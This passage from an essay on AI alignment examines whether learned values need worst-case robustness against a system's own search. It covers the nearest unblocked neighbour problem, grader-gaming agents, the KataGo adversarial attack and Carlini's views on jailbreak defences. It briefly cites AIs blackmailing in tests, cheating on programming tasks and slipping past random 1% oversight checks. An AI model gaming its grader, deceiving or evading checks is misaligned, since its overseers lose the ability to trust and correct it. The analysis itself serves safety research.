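Other kinds of error are less harmful. Suppose that quality and the score's error are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring option out of 10 then has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. Out of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The winning score overestimates quality on average (the optimiser's curse), but the wider search still finds better options. A wide search therefore needs worst-case robustness mainly when the score has rare and very large errors. Adversarial images suggest that image classifiers'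 scores have such errors.

### Honesty as a filter

Carlsmith thinks a value like honesty mostly works as a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Similarly, an AI would only have to recognise rogue actions and reject them, which is closer to classifying a picture than to generating the most cat-like picture possible. Carlsmith adds that even if an AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty looked for the most honest action, the result would probably be odd rather than catastrophic, because seizing power helps with almost any long-term goal but does not generally make an action more honest.

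An AI can select its filter's mistakes even when it is searching for something else. Suppose an AI has to make money and considers a million plans, half of them dishonest. Its filter lets through every honest plan and, by mistake, one dishonest plan in 10,000. That leaves 500,000 honest plans and 50 dishonest ones. The AI will pick a dishonest plan about once in 10,000 times if dishonest plans tend to earn the same as honest ones, but every time if every dishonest plan earns more than every honest one.

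AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. When a rule blocks one route to a goal, the AI takes a similar route that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his approach, and thinks it is worst when an AI has very many ways to take over. He still guesses that rules about actions are less dangerously fragile than long-term goals. He points out that nobody has given a detailed argument that a slight error in such rules would probably lead to catastrophe.

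### The dispute over faces

The argument that long-term goals are fragile goes back to Yudkowsky, who claimed in 2009 that leaving out a single component of human values could ruin the outcome. For example, an AI that valued good experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn from photographs do not leave out noses. On a website of computer-generated faces, she found almost none with a blatant abnormality, although she once saw a face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a program that learns from many examples is less likely to make either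 mistake. Grace accepts that such a program would still make small errors, but because people's values also differ, she thinks the question is how large an error is acceptable.

Critics replied that a face generator is the wrong comparison because it produces typical faces, whereas a powerful AI would look for the outcome its values rate highest. They thought a better comparison was the picture that gets the highest possible score from a program that rates how face-like pictures are, and they expected that picture not to look human.

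One answer was that a generator also has an extreme, the picture to which it assigns the highest probability, and that this picture is an ordinary face. The critics were not persuaded, because the most probable output is rarely the best. The most probable essay, for example, might just repeat a single word, which is no use to someone who wants an excellent essay.

A stronger answer was that an AI could use both programs together. It would look for a picture that is both face-like and realistic, roughly by maximising

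score(x) + λ · log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the generator assigns to picture x, and λ sets how much realism counts. Coloured noise might get a very high face score, but its probability would be so low that it would score lower overall than a realistic face. Some image generators work much like this, and they produce good pictures. The critics objected that this method favours familiar kinds of picture, and predicted that it would struggle to produce good faces if the generator had learned from every kind of picture except faces. An AI that had to plan something new could have the same trouble, because a good plan might look as improbable as a bad one.

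Others said the critics had missed Grace's point. She had claimed that learning from data does not leave out important features, and this can be true even if face scores have strange extremes. Davis accepts both points in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He thinks a failure from leaving one thing out has become less likely, but he warns that a score can be right about nearly all natural options and still be unsafe to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

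Davis's position seems right. Generated faces are good evidence of what a program can learn from examples, but not of how a search for the maximum of a score would end, because a generator does not run such a search. The pictures that Gaziv and colleagues made from noise are more relevant because they came from such a search, and people usually chose the intended category for them. Better training can therefore make the extremes of a learned score more human-like.

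### Does an agent try to fool its own values?

How hard an AI searches for such extremes may depend on what it wants. The researcher who described valuing candy as a collection of small influences also argued, in 2022, against building AIs whose main aim is a high rating from a grader, meaning any person or program that evaluates the AI's plans. Such an AI, unlike one that values what the ratings are meant to measure, has a strong reason to look for plans that mislead the grader.

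Imagine two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One comes to care about working hard, while the other cares only about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child grows cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he starts to work less and spend more time there. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that drawing a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million. The first child would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because that isn't hard work.

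On this view, developers create the need for worst-case robustness when they set one part of a system against another. A smarter grader would not help for long, because the planner would also get smarter and find the remaining errors.

Critics answered that any capable agent compares possible plans by how much it values their results, and that this comparison finds errors in how it values them even if the agent doesn't want to find them. For example, some programs that learn by trial and error plan with three networks: one proposes actions, one predicts their results, and one rates those results. If the third network rates a bad result much too highly, the program will steer towards it.

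The researcher's supporters replied that an agent that can steer its own thinking will avoid methods likely to mislead it and build its plans from ones that have worked before. A sensible person would not pay someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible, because that plan would probably not be good.

This reply works for errors that the agent would recognise as errors. But suppose an AI wants to make diamonds, and its concept of a diamond also covers a cheap crystal that people would never call one. When the AI discovers the crystal, it will conclude that it has found an excellent way to make diamonds. Only its programmers will see a mistake, so the AI's efforts to avoid fooling itself will not protect them.

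The AI might never come across the crystal. If only real diamonds earned it rewards during training, its habits of thought will lead it towards known ways of making diamonds, and the crystal may require different methods. A wide search could still find the crystal, especially if it is much easier to make. An agent with its own values is therefore likely to test its concepts less severely than one that pursues a grader's score, but it will still test them to some degree.

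Graders are also common in training, where the AI's motives matter less. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that most plans for aligning an AI use helper systems to train or check it. For example, a helper may rate the AI's answers, and training then adjusts the AI to get higher ratings. The agenda puts the risk that training will exploit the helper's errors at "high" for this method and "low to medium" for training that only imitates human examples. It treats a weak helper as more worrying than an aligned main system that outsiders can exploit, because the helper's errors can give the main system the wrong goals. An AI's own value may therefore need to be less robust than the helper used to train it.

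### Can training remove the errors?

In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether training could get rid of such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a system learned, meaning exploitable irregularities like those that adversarial images reveal. He did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them, or that anyone would have a competitive training method that avoided them by the time developers tried to build human-level AI from machine learning. He also expected that a system searching hard for ways to reach its goal would keep producing unusual inputs, some of which would trigger the irregularities.

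Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify all slightly altered images correctly than to classify most of them correctly. With enough of both, he thought, adversarial training would probably succeed. He also doubted that an AI must match human judgement exactly. He hoped for one that stayed very far from irreversible harm, even if it often made smaller mistakes, and he thought this might be much easier to learn than a precise boundary. Another participant doubted that irreversible harm could be separated from smaller mistakes in this way, because if people use an AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision it makes.

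Later work on images supports Christiano about what is possible and Yudkowsky about what is practical. Larger networks and more data have made classifiers much more robust, but matching human robustness with 2024 methods would take an impractical amount of computing power, even on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. Davis thought the results of Gaziv and colleagues suggested that the irregularities may be removable, though he allowed that it might be too early to say. Reznik and colleagues have since found disagreements between robust classifiers and people, which suggests that these classifiers still make errors on images farther from ordinary photographs.

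Go programs are closer to agents with goals, because they are built to beat an opponent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports an attack on KataGo, which shows that a program can play far better than any human and still not be robust. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games. KataGo became harder to beat when it searched further ahead, but the attack still worked at 10 million search steps, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. Two years later, engineers still could not make it withstand such attacks, according to *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

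In 2023, the FAR.AI researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it later, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. These were personal estimates, and the researchers set a low bar for a solution, close to Christiano's. A system could still make mistakes, as long as nobody could in practice exploit it to cause a catastrophe.

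It is also unclear how to apply adversarial training to values. A commenter on Davis's essay pointed out that the method needs a list of allowed changes and the correct label for each result. With photographs, researchers assume that a very small change leaves the label the same. They have no comparable rule for which changes to a plan leave it equally good. They could ask people to judge each altered plan, but that would be slow, and some plans might fool the people too.

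### New situations and extreme ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think that errors in rare situations will matter much more as AI becomes more capable. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, another page of the supplement, they argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, with more options than any human or AI before it, including technologies it had invented. They compare this with how almost everything that people in rich countries can eat today would have been extreme for their ancestors. If nearly every choice is extreme, an AI that misbehaves only in extreme cases could still misbehave often.

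They also think that unusual cases are the best evidence of what an AI wants. An AI that deeply wants to help and one whose strange drives usually happen to produce help will behave alike in ordinary cases. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* concludes that we have to look at the edge cases to tell them apart. Its worrying examples include blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks.

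Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence combines two ideas, novelty and selection. A new situation need not be difficult. Cat classifiers label most new cats correctly, because nobody chose those cats to cause errors. Selection is more dangerous, and here Yudkowsky and Soares cite Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell says that if a system's goal depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a system runs a factory with output as its only goal, and more pollution allows even slightly more output, it will pollute as much as it can.

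Carlsmith finds constant novelty plausible but thinks developers could avoid it. They could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at the new level before giving it riskier work. They could also keep training it on the tasks it actually does. If they check a random 1% of its work and the AI cannot tell which 1%, then the unchecked work, where it could get away with going rogue, is the same kind of work it is trained on. Carlsmith adds that a pessimist has to show that the AI's failures would involve seizing power rather than just being strange.

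Carlsmith's proposals depend on what developers choose to do and how well they can judge the AI's work. If a plan looks good to an AI because of an error in its concepts, it may also look good to the people who check it. If an AI takes a million actions and one of them is catastrophic, randomly checking 1% of them will miss it 99% of the time, and finding it afterwards might be too late. Carlsmith places most of his hope in AIs of intermediate ability, which could help find safer methods. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with strange drives.

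### Attackers

People are already searching for inputs that make AI systems fail. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that language models often look aligned when someone asks a harmful question directly, but that developers need alignment in the worst case. He says this partly because of attackers, but he also uses attacks to estimate how badly a system could fail when no one is attacking it.

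Carlini doubts that developers will reach this standard soon. One defence for image classifiers, published at a leading security conference, seemed to make a network more accurate under attack than on ordinary pictures. He suspected that the attack was changing the images in the wrong direction. He changed one character of the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%. He says he can test a defence for images in two days, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do the same for language models. Nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and an attacker can't adjust words in tiny steps, as they can with pixel values. Text may be easier to defend because it allows fewer variations, but it will be harder to tell whether a defence has worked.

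Carlini therefore advises safety researchers to choose problems they can solve without solving adversarial examples. The FAR.AI agenda similarly favours methods that remain safe even if their parts have weaknesses. A bank can employ clerks whom a skilled fraudster could fool, as long as large transfers need a second signature. Such measures reduce how robust any one system must be to keep things safe, but they do not make the system care more.

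A failure that comes from a system's own planning is stronger evidence about whether it cares than a failure caused by an attacker. In the first case, no outsider has misled the system, so the likelier explanations are that its value differs from ours or carries too little weight. The table concerns safety, and for each situation it gives the standard that applies when a failure would do serious harm.

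| Situation | What selects the inputs | Standard of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | People's everyday needs | High average-case accuracy on the inputs that actually arrive, with failures rare enough for the number of uses |
| Distribution shift | Changes in the world or in the system's tasks | High average-case accuracy on the new inputs too, which developers test before relying on the system |
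| Human attacker | A person looking for failures | Worst-case robustness on all inputs that the attacker can realistically find, or outside safeguards that limit the damage |
| The system's own search | Its planning, or training that pursues a grader's score | Worst-case robustness on all options that the search can reach, which is a larger set the wider the search |
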